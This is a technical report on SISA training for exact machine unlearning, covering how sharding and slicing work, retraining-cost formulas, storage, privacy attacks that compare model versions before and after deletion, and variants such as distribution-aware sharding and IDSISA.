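# SISA training: deleting data from a trained model by retraining only one part of it

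## How SISA training works and what it guarantees

SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training lets a provider delete individual training examples from a machine-learning model without retraining all of it. The provider splits the training data among several models, trains each one separately and combines their predictions. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model that was trained on it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Machine Unlearning* and tested it on classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs or shopping records into categories. The survey *SoK* (2026) still treats SISA as the representative method of exact unlearning, which means deletion after which the model has the same distribution as one trained without the deleted data.

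### Why nobody can simply subtract an example

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the California Consumer Privacy Act and Canada's privacy law PIPEDA all give people some right to have their personal data erased. In a database this means deleting a row, but a model trained on that row is a harder case because neural networks memorise some of their training data, and attackers can sometimes extract it. How far these laws apply to trained models is unsettled. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, blamed unclear regulation for the lack of an agreed standard for proving that a model no longer holds someone's data.

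Removing an example's influence from a trained network is difficult because each training step builds on the previous ones. At each step, the program measures the model's error on a small random batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it. An example used early in training therefore affects every later update, including updates computed from other people's data. The starting parameters are also random, so the same dataset can lead to many different final models. No efficient method computes exactly what a large network would have looked like without one particular example, so there is no known quantity to subtract. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, avoided this problem for algorithms whose queries to the data are all fixed in advance. Deep networks do not meet that condition, since each update depends on the ones before.

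Bourtoule and colleagues define success by comparing two procedures. In the first, the provider trains on a dataset that includes a person's data and then carries out a deletion request, which is a demand to remove one or more named training examples and their influence on the model. In the second, the provider runs the same training method on a dataset that never included that data. Training is random, so each procedure yields a distribution of possible models, and the method achieves exact unlearning when the two distributions are identical. After a deletion, a SISA model therefore has to match a SISA model trained without the example, but it may still differ a good deal from the single large network that the provider could have trained instead.

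Retraining from scratch meets this definition trivially, but Mercuri and colleagues note that a modern deep model can take weeks and millions of dollars to train, which is too much to spend on every request. Differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much any one example can change the result of training, does not meet the definition. The limit, written ε, is always above zero in a useful model, so each example keeps some influence. Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot point out in *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* that a model trained with ε set to zero could not learn anything.

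A third option is approximate unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to resemble a retrained one without guaranteeing that it matches. Some methods limit the difference. Under the "ε-certified removal" that Mercuri and colleagues describe, the probability of any given output after the deletion must be within a factor of e^ε of its probability after full retraining. With ε = 0.1, that allows a difference of about 10%. At ε = 0, the predictions match exactly, and the model can still learn because it is compared with a retrained model rather than one that must ignore everyone's data. SISA aims for ε = 0 and achieves it by arranging the training in advance.

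### The four parts

The provider first divides the N training examples at random into S disjoint shards of roughly equal size and trains a separate model, called a constituent model, on each shard. Ordinary ensembles often train several models on the same example, which can improve accuracy, but in SISA deleting that example would then require retraining all of those models.

Isolation means that the constituent models exchange nothing during training, so each shard influences only its own model. Large training runs, by contrast, commonly spread data over many machines that keep exchanging gradients, the numbers that determine which way each parameter moves. Isolation also rules out boosting, a standard technique in which later models learn from the mistakes of earlier ones, because it would let one shard influence a model trained on another. With isolation, each model learns from only a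 fraction of the data, which may make it weaker.

Slicing reduces the amount of retraining within a shard. The provider divides each shard into R slices and adds them one at a time. It first trains on slice 1 from a random start and saves the parameters as a checkpoint. It then continues from that checkpoint on slices 1 and 2 together and saves again. The last step trains on the whole shard and produces the finished constituent model. Each checkpoint therefore depends only on the slices added up to that point.

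Early steps use little data and run quickly, so Bourtoule and colleagues raise the number of epochs (passes through the data) to keep the total work constant. With R equal steps, the average pass covers (R + 1)/(2R) of the shard. If a shard would need e′ epochs without slicing, the provider therefore needs e = (2R/(R + 1)) × e′ epochs in all. That is a third more epochs for two slices and nearly twice as many for a large number of slices.

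Slicing works only if a model can resume training from a checkpoint. Models trained by gradient descent can do this, including neural networks, logistic regression and some support vector machines, but decision trees cannot. The algorithm that builds a tree finds the question that best separates the classes, splits the data on it, and repeats within each branch. New data may change which question is best at the top, which invalidates every split below it, so the algorithm has to rebuild the tree from scratch and a checkpoint saves no work. Sharding still works for trees because it changes only which examples each tree receives.

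All S constituent models process each new input, and the provider combines their outputs. The simplest rule is a majority vote on the label. Averaging the models' probabilities keeps more information, such as a close second choice. Neither rule is fitted to the training data, which matters for the guarantee because a fitted rule would carry traces of the deleted example. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a controller to decide which constituent model to trust on each input. The gain in accuracy was modest, and the controller itself would have needed retraining whenever someone withdrew an example it had learned from.

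### One deletion, step by step

Take a provider with 12 examples, 3 shards and 2 slices per shard. After shuffling, the examples fall as follows.

| Shard | Slice 1 | Slice 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 9, 10 | 11, 12 |

Suppose three epochs would be enough without slicing. The formula above then gives four epochs with slicing, two for each step. For shard B, the provider makes two passes over examples 5 and 6 and saves checkpoint B1, then makes two passes over examples 5 to 8 and saves B2, the finished constituent model. Counting repeats, this processes 4 + 8 = 12 examples, the same as three passes over all four.

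Now the person behind example 7 asks the provider to delete it. The provider checks its index of where each example went and finds example 7 in slice 2 of shard B. It restores B1, the last checkpoint saved before training on example 7, makes two passes over examples 5, 6 and 8, and saves the result as the new B2. It then deletes the old B2 and example 7. Models A and C don't change. This takes 6 uses of an example, compared with 33 for three epochs of full retraining on the remaining 11 examples.

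The next prediction uses the new B's vote. If A and the old B labelled a photograph "cat" and C labelled it "dog", the answer was "cat". If the new B labels it "dog", the answer changes to "dog".

Deleting example 5 would take more computation, since both checkpoints in shard B depend on it. The provider would start again from random parameters, train on example 6 alone, then on 6, 7 and 8, and replace both B1 and B2. If requests for 5 and 7 arrived together, one retraining from the earliest affected slice would remove both examples.

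The guarantee follows from tracking where each example was used. Models A and C never used example 7, B1 was produced before it was used, and the new step leaves it out, so every remaining parameter comes from a computation that could have run if the example had never existed. This argument holds only if the random assignment of the other examples doesn't depend on example 7 and the deletion request doesn't depend on the model. The second condition fails when people decide what to delete after seeing the model's outputs.

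### Where the guarantee stops

SISA's guarantee assumes that the provider actually does the retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest provider, and their definition of unlearning makes dishonesty hard to catch. Two training runs on the same data give different parameters, and runs on different data can in principle give the same ones, so inspecting the finished model proves little about whether the data was removed. They suggest that providers publish their code or that regulators audit it. Mercuri and colleagues want a "certificate of unlearning" with enough information for an auditor to repeat past deletions.

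Users could also test for deletion themselves by planting an unusual pattern in their data and giving it a specific label. A model should reliably give that label only if it trained on the planted data, so it should stop doing so after a real deletion. The test looks weak against SISA, though, because a pattern confined to one shard reaches only one constituent model, and the others would probably outvote it even before the deletion.

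The guarantee also covers only the specific examples named for deletion. If ten news articles in the training data describe the same court case, deleting one of them leaves a model that still contains information about the case, as would full retraining without that article. Mercuri and colleagues similarly note that a retrained model may do well on the deleted examples simply because similar ones remain. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) explains that matching a retrained model protects someone's privacy only when the remaining data carry little information about the deleted data. That may be roughly true for a unique medical record, but it is not true for a photograph with many copies in the training data.

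### What two versions of a model reveal

The definition applies only to the model after the deletion. Someone who also saw the earlier model can compare the two, and the deleted example is the reason they differ.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, turned this into a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a model's training data included a given example. The attacker cannot see inside either version of the model, but can submit the example to both and record the class probabilities each returns. A classifier then takes the two lists of probabilities, either joined together or as a difference, and decides whether the example was in the first training set and missing from the second. To train this classifier, the attacker builds imitation models on their own data, deletes examples one at a time, retrains, and records how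 the outputs change. Examples that no imitation model ever used serve as negative cases.

Chen and colleagues first attacked models they had retrained from scratch after a single deletion. They scored the attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen deleted example above a randomly chosen unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they ran a conventional attack that uses only the original model.

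| Data and model under attack | AUC with both versions | AUC with the original only |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram check-ins, logistic regression | 0.983 | 0.490 |
| Traffic accidents, decision tree | 0.929 | 0.501 |
| Census records, decision tree | 0.882 | 0.497 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, DenseNet | 0.881 | 0.630 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet50 | 0.719 | 0.548 |
| Handwritten digits, small neural network | 0.511 | 0.496 |

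In the first three rows, the original model revealed essentially nothing, and the deletion request exposed the person. The last row shows that this does not always happen. Deleting more examples at once also weakens the signal. For logistic regression on the check-in data, removing 0.2% of the examples at once lowered the AUC from 0.972 to 0.842.

The attack had a lower AUC against SISA than against full retraining. Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of model on the check-in data, using five shards and averaging the constituent models' probabilities. They think aggregation dilutes the influence of any one example, which makes sense, since only one of the five models changes and averaging reduces that change to a fifth of its size. They took the result as a reason to deploy methods like SISA.

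Later evidence makes that advice look too hopeful. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) built a stronger attack that sorts examples into deleted, retained and never seen, a task where random guessing is right a third of the time. On ResNet-18 image classifiers, the attack scored 95.6% against SISA and 92.5% against full retraining on TinyImageNet, 82.3% and 80.0% on CIFAR-100, and about 59% against both on CINIC-10. On all three datasets, it identified deleted examples better under SISA than under full retraining. Even an adapted version of Chen and colleagues' attack did better against SISA than against full retraining on two of the three. The 2020 result came from one dataset with five shards, so it should not be treated as a general property of SISA.

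People who never requested a deletion can also lose privacy. When Fu and colleagues ran an older single-model attack on SISA, it recognised 63% of the retained CIFAR-100 examples as training data before the deletion and 74% afterwards. Both figures are averages over randomly chosen examples, and *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that such averages understate the leakage because some examples leave a much stronger mark on the model than others.

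With language models, the attacker can recover actual text. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. They gave an attacker the first half of each deleted passage from the MUSE benchmark. For Phi-1.5, the retrained model alone reproduced the second half exactly in 0.4% of cases, so the deletion had worked as defined. The original model alone reproduced it in 10.1% of cases, and the attacker recovered it in 22.4% by using both models.

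Papers disagree about how often an attacker could have access to both the old and new versions of a model. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that compliance usually requires the provider to take the old model offline at once, which leaves nothing to compare. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) argues that users can often query both versions so that they can confirm a deletion took place. The second view seems more accurate for models whose weights are public, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. For a model behind an interface, taking the old version down stops new queries, but an attacker can still use saved answers if they asked about the right example beforehand.

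A provider can make the comparison less informative, with some drawbacks. Publishing only the predicted label, which a SISA system with majority voting can do naturally, lowered the score of Chen and colleagues' attack to nearly 0.5. Fu and colleagues' attack weakened less, falling from 62.9% to 53.3% on a small CIFAR-10 network after full retraining. Training both versions with differential privacy reduced that attack to 34.6%, about the level of guessing, but the network's accuracy on new images fell from 68% to 50%.

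## How much retraining it saves

With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handles one deletion request with an average of about a thirtieth of the work of full retraining. If the provider handles 60 requests together, SISA saves less than a fifth of the work. These figures use formulas from Bourtoule and colleagues, who assume that requests fall evenly across the data and that each one covers a single example.

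### Counting examples instead of hours

Running times vary with hardware and software, so Bourtoule and colleagues measure retraining by the number of examples the provider must reprocess. The speed-up is the number for full retraining divided by the number for SISA. To check that this count tracks real time, they trained on one graphics card with growing portions of two datasets, Purchase (shopping records) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), adding data in steps of 10% and repeating the measurements five times. Training time rose in proportion to the number of examples, within the margin of error. They don't account for parallel hardware. Several shards can retrain at once on separate machines, but a provider could also spread full retraining over the same machines.

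The smallest step in that check was 10% of the data, while one of 20 shards holds only 5%. Training time does not always keep falling as shards shrink. In *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026), training the whole system took 83 seconds with 5 shards and 326 seconds with 20, or about 16 seconds per model in both cases, even though each of the 20 shards held a quarter as much data. Retraining a single shard took about 5.6 to 6.5 seconds in most configurations. Going from 5 to 20 shards therefore roughly quadrupled the initial training time and did little or nothing to speed up a deletion.

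### One request at a time, or many together

Under sequential processing, the provider retrains after every request. The first request affects one shard, so each pass over the data covers N/S − 1 examples. Later requests cost slightly less because earlier deletions have shrunk the shards. By the time request number i arrives, the average shard has lost (i − 1)/S examples. Adding up the K requests gives an expected cost of

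K(N/S − 1) − K(K − 1)/(2S).

When the number of deletion requests, K, is tiny compared with the number of training examples, N, SISA processes about KN/S examples in total during retraining, where S is the number of shards. Retraining on the whole dataset after each request would process about KN examples, so the speed-up stays near S for any K this small.

Under batch processing, the provider collects K requests and retrains once. Any one request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all K miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K). Each shard held N/S examples, and the K deleted ones drop out, which leaves an expected cost of

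N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

When K deletion requests are handled together, the alternative to SISA is a single full retraining on the remaining N − K examples. With 20 shards, SISA is 20 times as fast as full retraining for one request, about 1.6 times as fast for 20 requests and only 1.05 times as fast for 60.

Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at three requests per shard (K = 3S). At that point (1 − 1/S)^K is close to e^−3, or 5%, so about 95% of the shards need retraining whatever S is. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, put it at roughly S log S requests, where the expected number of untouched shards falls to about one. For 20 shards, both rules give 60 requests. For 100 shards, the first gives 300 and the second 460.

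Handling deletion requests one at a time with SISA can take more computation than waiting and retraining the whole model once. Suppose a provider with 20 shards and N training examples receives 60 requests. If it handles them one at a time, it processes about 3N examples with SISA, a twentyfold speed-up over the 60N needed for 60 full retrainings. If it waits and handles them together, it processes about 0.95N with SISA and N without it. Sequential SISA is therefore useful when the provider has to act on each request promptly.

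Training on one shard and discarding the rest of the data requires even less retraining. Only one deletion request in S affects the model, so on average this method needs S times less retraining than sequential SISA. Bourtoule and colleagues used it as a baseline but rejected it because its accuracy falls quickly as the shard gets smaller. The choice of method therefore depends on accuracy as well as the amount of retraining.

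### What slicing adds

To find the saving from slicing, let D = N/S be the number of examples in a shard and e′, as before, the epochs it would need without slicing. Each of the R steps then runs for 2e′/(R + 1) epochs, and step j covers jD/R examples. If the deleted example is in slice r, the provider repeats steps r to R. Summing their costs gives

e′D × (1 − r(r − 1)/(R(R + 1))).

The example is equally likely to be in any slice, and the average of r(r − 1) over all R slices is (R² − 1)/3. The expected cost is therefore

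e′D × (2/3 + 1/(3R)).

With two slices, a deletion request repeats 5/6 of the shard's training on average. In the earlier worked example, training the shard processes 12 examples, counting repeats. A request repeats all 12 if the deleted example is in slice 1 but only 8 if it is in slice 2, for an average of 10 (ignoring the small saving from leaving out the deleted example itself).

As the number of slices, R, grows, the expected computation falls towards 2/3 of that needed to retrain the whole shard, so the expected speed-up from slicing never exceeds 1.5. The checkpoints let retraining skip only the early steps, which take the least computation. With 50 slices, deleting data from slice 25 still takes 76% as much computation as retraining the whole shard.

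With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the combined speed-up for an average request is about 30, because slicing gives an expected speed-up of 1.485 and sharding multiplies it by 20. The speed-up is much larger for the one request in 50 that falls in the last slice, since the provider then repeats only the final step. In that case, slicing gives a speed-up of (R + 1)/2, where R is the number of slices. For 50 slices that is 25.5, and multiplying by 20 shards gives 510.

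Batching also makes slicing less effective, because the provider has to restart from the earliest slice that any request has hit. With many slices and k requests in the same shard, the formula in Bourtoule and colleagues' appendix approaches 1 − 2/((k + 1)(k + 2)) as a fraction of the work of retraining the whole shard. That is 2/3 for one request, 5/6 for two and 9/10 for three. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) points out that requests hitting the first slice of every shard force the provider to retrain from scratch, which could happen after 20 requests if there are 20 shards.

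The speed-up from slicing is limited to 1.5 times because SISA trains on the earlier slices again at every step, so the limit doesn't apply to a model trained on each example only once. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) describes language models that needed just one epoch of fine-tuning, so its experiments dropped slicing. Deleting an example then requires repeating the training from the point where that example appeared, which is half of one shard's training on average. This doubles the speed-up from sharding.

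### The published speed-ups

Bourtoule and colleagues report four combined speed-ups, all with batch processing, 20 shards and 50 slices. The table compares them with the formulas' predictions. The three columns between "Requests" and "Reported speed-up" were calculated for this report.

| Dataset | Training examples | Requests | Expected shards retrained | Predicted, sharding alone | Predicted, with slicing | Reported speed-up |
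|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 128,545 | 4 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 8.01 |
| Purchase | 250,000 | 8 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.63 |
| SVHN | 604,833 | 18 | 12.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 39 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.36 |

Of the four datasets, Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 categories, has the highest speed-up. The paper classes it as a complex task, so SISA does not always save less retraining on harder tasks. The abstract could easily suggest that it does, because it presents Purchase and SVHN as simple tasks and ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, as a complex one.

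The speed-up was smaller for datasets that received more deletion requests. Bourtoule and colleagues deleted about 0.003% of each dataset, so the larger datasets received more requests and more of their shards had to be retrained. With four requests, ImageNet would have a speed-up of about 8 times, and with one request, about 30 times. Task difficulty affects the loss of accuracy, which is a separate drawback.

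### How many requests to expect

Bourtoule and colleagues also find that sharding helps while requests stay below 0.075% of the dataset, and that slicing with 20 shards helps below 0.003%. These percentages don't transfer well to other datasets, because the formulas depend on the number of requests per shard. With 20 shards, the 3S limit of 60 requests is 0.024% of Purchase but only 0.010% of SVHN. For the limit to reach 0.075%, Purchase would need about 63 shards and SVHN about 151.

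The slicing limit is also gradual. At 60 requests and 20 shards, sharding alone gives a speed-up of 1.05. Adding 50 slices raises it to about 1.2, because some shards receive only one or two requests and their early checkpoints remain usable.

Bourtoule and colleagues respond to the objection that these ranges are very narrow by arguing that real deletion requests are rarer still. They cite Google's figures on the right to be forgotten, which suggest a rate of about one request per million records. They add that large organisations have much bigger datasets than those tested in the paper, so even a modest speed-up would save a lot of money.

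The first part of the reply holds for datasets of the size tested. At one request per million examples, ImageNet would receive one or two. But the number of requests grows with the dataset, while the 3S limit does not. A dataset of 60 million examples would produce 60 requests, and handling them in a single batch would remove nearly all the benefit of 20 shards. A billion examples would produce 1,000 requests, and the provider would need more than 333 shards to stay within the limit. It could instead retrain more often in smaller batches, which restores the speed-up per batch but increases the total work. Google's figures also concern requests to remove links from search results, and people may ask for training data to be deleted more or less often.

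The formulas count examples, but one person may have contributed many. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) report in *IDSISA* that a typical request in their setting affects eight or nine of ten randomly filled shards. By the batch formula, deleting only about 15 to 22 examples would affect that many. A user with a few dozen photographs in the training data could therefore trigger an almost complete retraining, unless the provider had kept that user's examples together.

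SISA saves almost no time on larger deletions. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025), it took nearly as long as full retraining after random deletions of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the training data. The experiments used three shards with five slices each and three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and animal faces (AFHQ).

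Jasiorski and colleagues timed SISA on the assumption that every shard needed an update. They call this pessimistic and expect retraining to take less time in practice, but the assumption is realistic when 5% of the data is deleted at random. With three shards, the chance that 30 random deletions miss at least one shard is only about 1 in 64,000, and 5% of even their smallest dataset is several hundred images. The first slice of every shard would almost certainly lose examples too, so the checkpoints would not help either.

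The timings also show that SISA need not slow the initial training. With SISA, it took 147 seconds on MNIST, compared with 167 for a single model, and 1,745 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,782. This is consistent with each example still going to only one model. The retraining saving disappeared after a 5% deletion because the provider had to repeat nearly all of the initial training.

### Storing the checkpoints

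Slicing takes extra storage, because the provider has to keep S × R checkpoints for S shards with R slices each. For 20 shards with 50 slices each, that is 1,000 checkpoints. S K and colleagues needed about 4.5 GB for 10 shards with 10 slices each, using ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters. At the same size per checkpoint, 1,000 checkpoints would need about 45 GB.

Bourtoule and colleagues consider the saved retraining time worth the extra storage. When they wrote the paper, cloud storage cost between $0.023 and $0.058 per gigabyte per month, while the cheapest graphics processors rented for between $0.25 and $0.90 per hour. At those prices, storing 45 GB would cost between one and three dollars a month. They add that many providers already save checkpoints during training, so slicing may require little more than changing the order of the data.

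Storage is a more serious concern for larger models. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints would fill 14 terabytes. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls SISA impractical for large language models because of the computation and memory needed to save checkpoints, retrain and run the models. Storage seems the weakest part of that objection, because 14 terabytes would cost only about $320 to $810 a month at the prices above, which is little compared with the cost of training and running 20 models of that size.

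A provider can also cut storage without losing much speed. Going from 50 slices to 20 removes 60% of the checkpoints and lowers the expected speed-up from slicing only slightly, from 1.49 times to 1.46 times. Five slices need a tenth of the original storage and still give a speed-up of 1.36 times. Bourtoule and colleagues also found little benefit beyond about 20 slices.

Reducing the number of shards loses more of the saving, since sharding provides most of it. More shards are needed when deletion requests are frequent, but each one adds another model to train, store and run. *SoK* describes this conflict as unresolved and gives it as one reason many developers of large models use approximate unlearning.

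## Deletion requests that are uneven or chosen after seeing the model

The savings calculated so far assume every example is equally likely to be deleted, but real requests probably cluster. Bourtoule and colleagues expect them to depend on how a company uses the data, on attitudes to privacy where people live, and on news of misuse.

Suppose 60 of 100,000 people are very likely to ask for deletion. A random split into 20 shards puts about three of them in each, so if all 60 ask at once, nearly every model needs retraining, as with any other batch of 60. If the provider could predict these requests and put all 60 people in one shard, it would retrain only one model.

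### Sorting examples by their chance of deletion

Bourtoule and colleagues propose distribution-aware sharding, which assigns examples to shards by how likely each is to be deleted. Their algorithm sorts the examples from lowest to highest deletion probability and fills one shard at a time, adding up the probabilities to get the shard's expected number of requests. It starts a new shard when the next example would bring that total to a chosen constant C. With C = 0.1, a shard can hold about 100 examples that each have a 0.1% chance of deletion, but only about 10 with a 1% chance. The method assumes that the provider knows the probabilities precisely and that they stay roughly constant.

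"Machine Unlearning" used SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, to simulate a company with users in three countries, each with a different probability of deletion. With 19 shards, the distribution-aware system reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for uniform sharding, but had to retrain on fewer examples.

That saving is hard to explain. The algorithm gives every shard the same expected number of requests, so a request is equally likely to fall in any of them. The average shard holds N/S examples, so a request requires retraining on N/S examples on average, the same as with S uniform shards. Batching doesn't explain the saving either, because a batch is as likely to miss any given shard as it would be under uniform sharding. Bourtoule and colleagues don't state how many uniform shards they compared against. A comparison with fewer than 19 would explain the saving, but would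 also make the accuracy gap harder to interpret, since larger shards tend to give better models.

Other arrangements do save work. The table shows how much of the data the provider would have to retrain on with 20 shards if 10% of the examples account for 90% of the requests. These figures are this report's own calculations and leave out the effect of slicing.

| Arrangement | Shards for likely and unlikely deleters | One request | 60 requests together |
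|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Mixed | 5% | 95% |
| Equal expected requests (the published algorithm) | 18 and 2 | 5% | 95% |
| Separate groups, equal shard sizes | 2 and 18 | 5% | 36% |
| Square-root rule | 10 and 10 | 1.8% | 51% |

The published algorithm puts 45% of the data in each of the two shards for unlikely deleters, and one request in ten hits one of these shards, which cancels the benefit of the 18 small ones. The square-root rule allots shards to each group in proportion to the square root of its share of the data times its share of the requests. This minimises the average retraining for a single request, which falls to 0.36 N/S in the example. For the three countries in the simulation, the same rule would give about 0.79 N/S. For large batches, separate groups with equal shard sizes work better, because most requests then fall in the same two shards.

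Unequal shards also give models trained on little data too much weight in the vote. In the example, the published algorithm would give 18 of the 20 votes to models that were each trained on about 0.6% of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues leave a better way of combining such models to future work.

Instead of making the shards unequal, a provider can change the order of the slices. If it spreads the data of people likely to request deletion evenly over all shards but puts it in the last 5 of 50 slices, a request requires repeating about 18% of one shard's training on average, compared with 67% for random slices. However, each model would train on those people's data only near the end, which could make it less accurate for them.

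### Removing a whole class

Requests can also cluster by content, as when a provider has to remove a whole category of images. With random slicing, every slice contains examples of the category, so the provider has to restart training from the beginning. Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, assigned each class of CIFAR-10 photographs to a single shard and filled the slices class by class. To remove a class, the provider then restarts that shard from the checkpoint before the class's slice. At each step they trained on the new slice and a 30% sample of the earlier ones, whereas standard SISA uses all the earlier slices in full. Without the sample, the network could no longer recognise the earlier classes.

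With two shards, class-by-class slicing shortened retraining from 18.7 to 16.7 seconds for three slices and from 18.1 to 15.5 seconds for five. With three shards, it lengthened retraining from 10.2 to 15.1 seconds for three slices and from 10.0 to 14.3 seconds for five. Full retraining took about 70 seconds, so nearly all the saving came from sharding.

The most accurate version adds a gating network, which sends each image to one constituent model. Mahi and colleagues train the gating network on images from every shard and leave it unchanged after a deletion, arguing that it learned shard numbers, not class labels. But it learned those numbers partly from the deleted images, so the complete system does not achieve exact unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues rejected a trained controller partly for this reason. Mahi and colleagues also say the system never predicts the deleted class, which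 they take as confirmation of exact unlearning, but it would pass that test even if the gating network still carried traces of the deleted images.

### Grouping by influence, and teaching between shards

IDSISA, a method by S K and colleagues, aims to put examples that people will delete together in the same shard, without using deletion probabilities. It first trains a baseline model on all the data for three epochs. It uses that model to group examples with similar features and estimate how strongly each one affects predictions. It then favours placing the most influential examples of each group in the same shard.

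S K and colleagues say in one place that a typical request then affects 2 to 4 of 10 shards, and in another that it affects 4 to 5. The requests in their detailed results affected more. Removing five kinds of large carnivore from CIFAR-100 affected 7 shards, and removing either 1,000 film reviews or 500 scattered CIFAR-10 images affected 8. With random sharding, each of these requests affected all 10.

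Retraining fewer shards saved little or no time. Across the five main tests, deletion with IDSISA ranged from 6.4% faster to 6.7% slower than with SISA. On CIFAR-100, retraining three fewer shards saved 5 seconds out of 920. The exception was deleting the 500 scattered images, which took 3,720 seconds instead of 5,210, a saving far outside the range claimed in the paper. In the main CIFAR-10 test, removing all 5,000 cat images took 81 minutes with IDSISA and 87 with SISA. Training all ten SISA shards originally took only 60 minutes, so starting SISA again would have been faster than either method.

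The same test gives reason to doubt that the deletion worked. Afterwards, IDSISA still labelled 12.3% of cat images correctly, and SISA 18.6%. A network trained without cat images should almost never predict "cat", and Mahi and colleagues found no predictions of the class they had deleted. S K and colleagues instead treat 10% as the lowest accuracy to expect, because that is the rate of random guessing among ten classes.

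IDSISA also retrains models differently from SISA. Half of the training objective rewards a model for matching the true labels, and the other half rewards it for matching the averaged probabilities from the models whose shards the request did not affect. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of what those models have learned. In the CIFAR-10 test, accuracy on the remaining classes was 84.7%, compared with 83.2% for SISA.

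Distillation breaks the isolation that SISA's guarantee depends on. Suppose shard A's model is used as a teacher when shard B is retrained, and someone later deletes an example from A. Retraining A removes the example's influence from A's model, but B's model has already learned from a model that used it. S K and colleagues therefore keep a graph of which shard taught which. When a request arrives, the provider finds the shards that held the deleted data and every shard they taught, directly or through others. It restores each of these to a checkpoint from before the contamination and retrains it, using only unaffected shards as teachers. If every shard is affected, it retrains without distillation.

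This removes every path from the deleted example to the current models, but it can require more retraining. In a stress test of eight consecutive class deletions, the requests directly affected 48 shards, summed over all eight, and tracing the teaching links raised that to 61. Two of the eight requests required retraining all 10 shards. In a second test, which alternated class deletions with scattered ones, tracing the links added no retraining, mainly because the scattered requests already affected nearly every shard.

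### When the partition itself depends on deleted data

SISA's guarantee requires that the placement of the remaining examples doesn't depend on the deleted one. The sorting algorithm of Bourtoule and colleagues violates this slightly. If an example had never existed, its shard and the shards after it would have ended later in the sorted list. A provider can avoid the problem by reserving certain shards for each country and randomly assigning each person to one of their country's shards, so that nobody's placement depends on anyone else's data.

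IDSISA has a more serious version of the problem, because it builds the partition with a model trained on everyone's data. When S K and colleagues recomputed the partition without the cat images, 6.2% of the remaining images moved to a different shard, so full retraining would have produced different models. They acknowledge that the partition still reflects deleted data and claim only "causal exactness", which means that the computation of the retrained parameters uses no deleted example and nothing derived from a contaminated model. IDSISA doesn't meet a strict reading of even this definition, because its partition comes from a baseline model trained on the deleted data.

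S K and colleagues exempt the partition, comparing it to other choices made on a full dataset, such as tuning the training settings. They also say IDSISA shares the imprint with SISA, but a random partition has no imprint. They suggest limiting the imprint by clustering the data with differential privacy but have not implemented this. It is still unknown how much anyone could learn about one person from the partition.

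### Effects on fairness

Bourtoule and colleagues warned that grouping together the people likely to request deletion could make predictions less fair, because the people a model disadvantages may be the ones who want their data deleted. Zhang, Pan and colleagues tested this in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), using three datasets for predicting income, bank customers' decisions and reoffending. They deleted half of the data from one group, such as women or men, and measured disparate impact. This is the rate of favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group divided by the rate for the advantaged group, so a value of 1 means equal rates.

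SISA with likely deleters grouped in the same shards came closest to equal rates in nine of ten cases, ahead of full retraining and an approximate method. When the deletions were spread evenly over the data, no method had a clear advantage. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to future work, but grouping may confine the damage to a few models, which the others can outvote. The result is encouraging, but it comes from small networks and very large deletions. A model with equal rates can also be wrong about many individuals.

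### Requests that depend on the model

People may also ask for their data to be deleted because of what they see in a model or its outputs. These are called adaptive deletion requests. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes a case in which security researchers show that a public model leaks data about a minority group, and members of that group then ask for deletion.

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, proved that a close variant of SISA achieves exact unlearning when the deletion requests are fixed in advance. Such requests don't depend on the random partition, so the remaining examples are still randomly partitioned after the deletions, as they would be after full retraining.

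Adaptive requests can break this guarantee. In Gupta and colleagues' counterexample, every training example appears twice and the provider uses three shards. Each constituent model is a lookup table that gives the right label for examples it has seen and a blank for the rest. If the two copies fall in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time, two of the three models vote for the right label. If they fall in the same shard, only one model does, and the other two outvote it with blanks. Anyone who sees the outputs can therefore tell which pairs share a shard.

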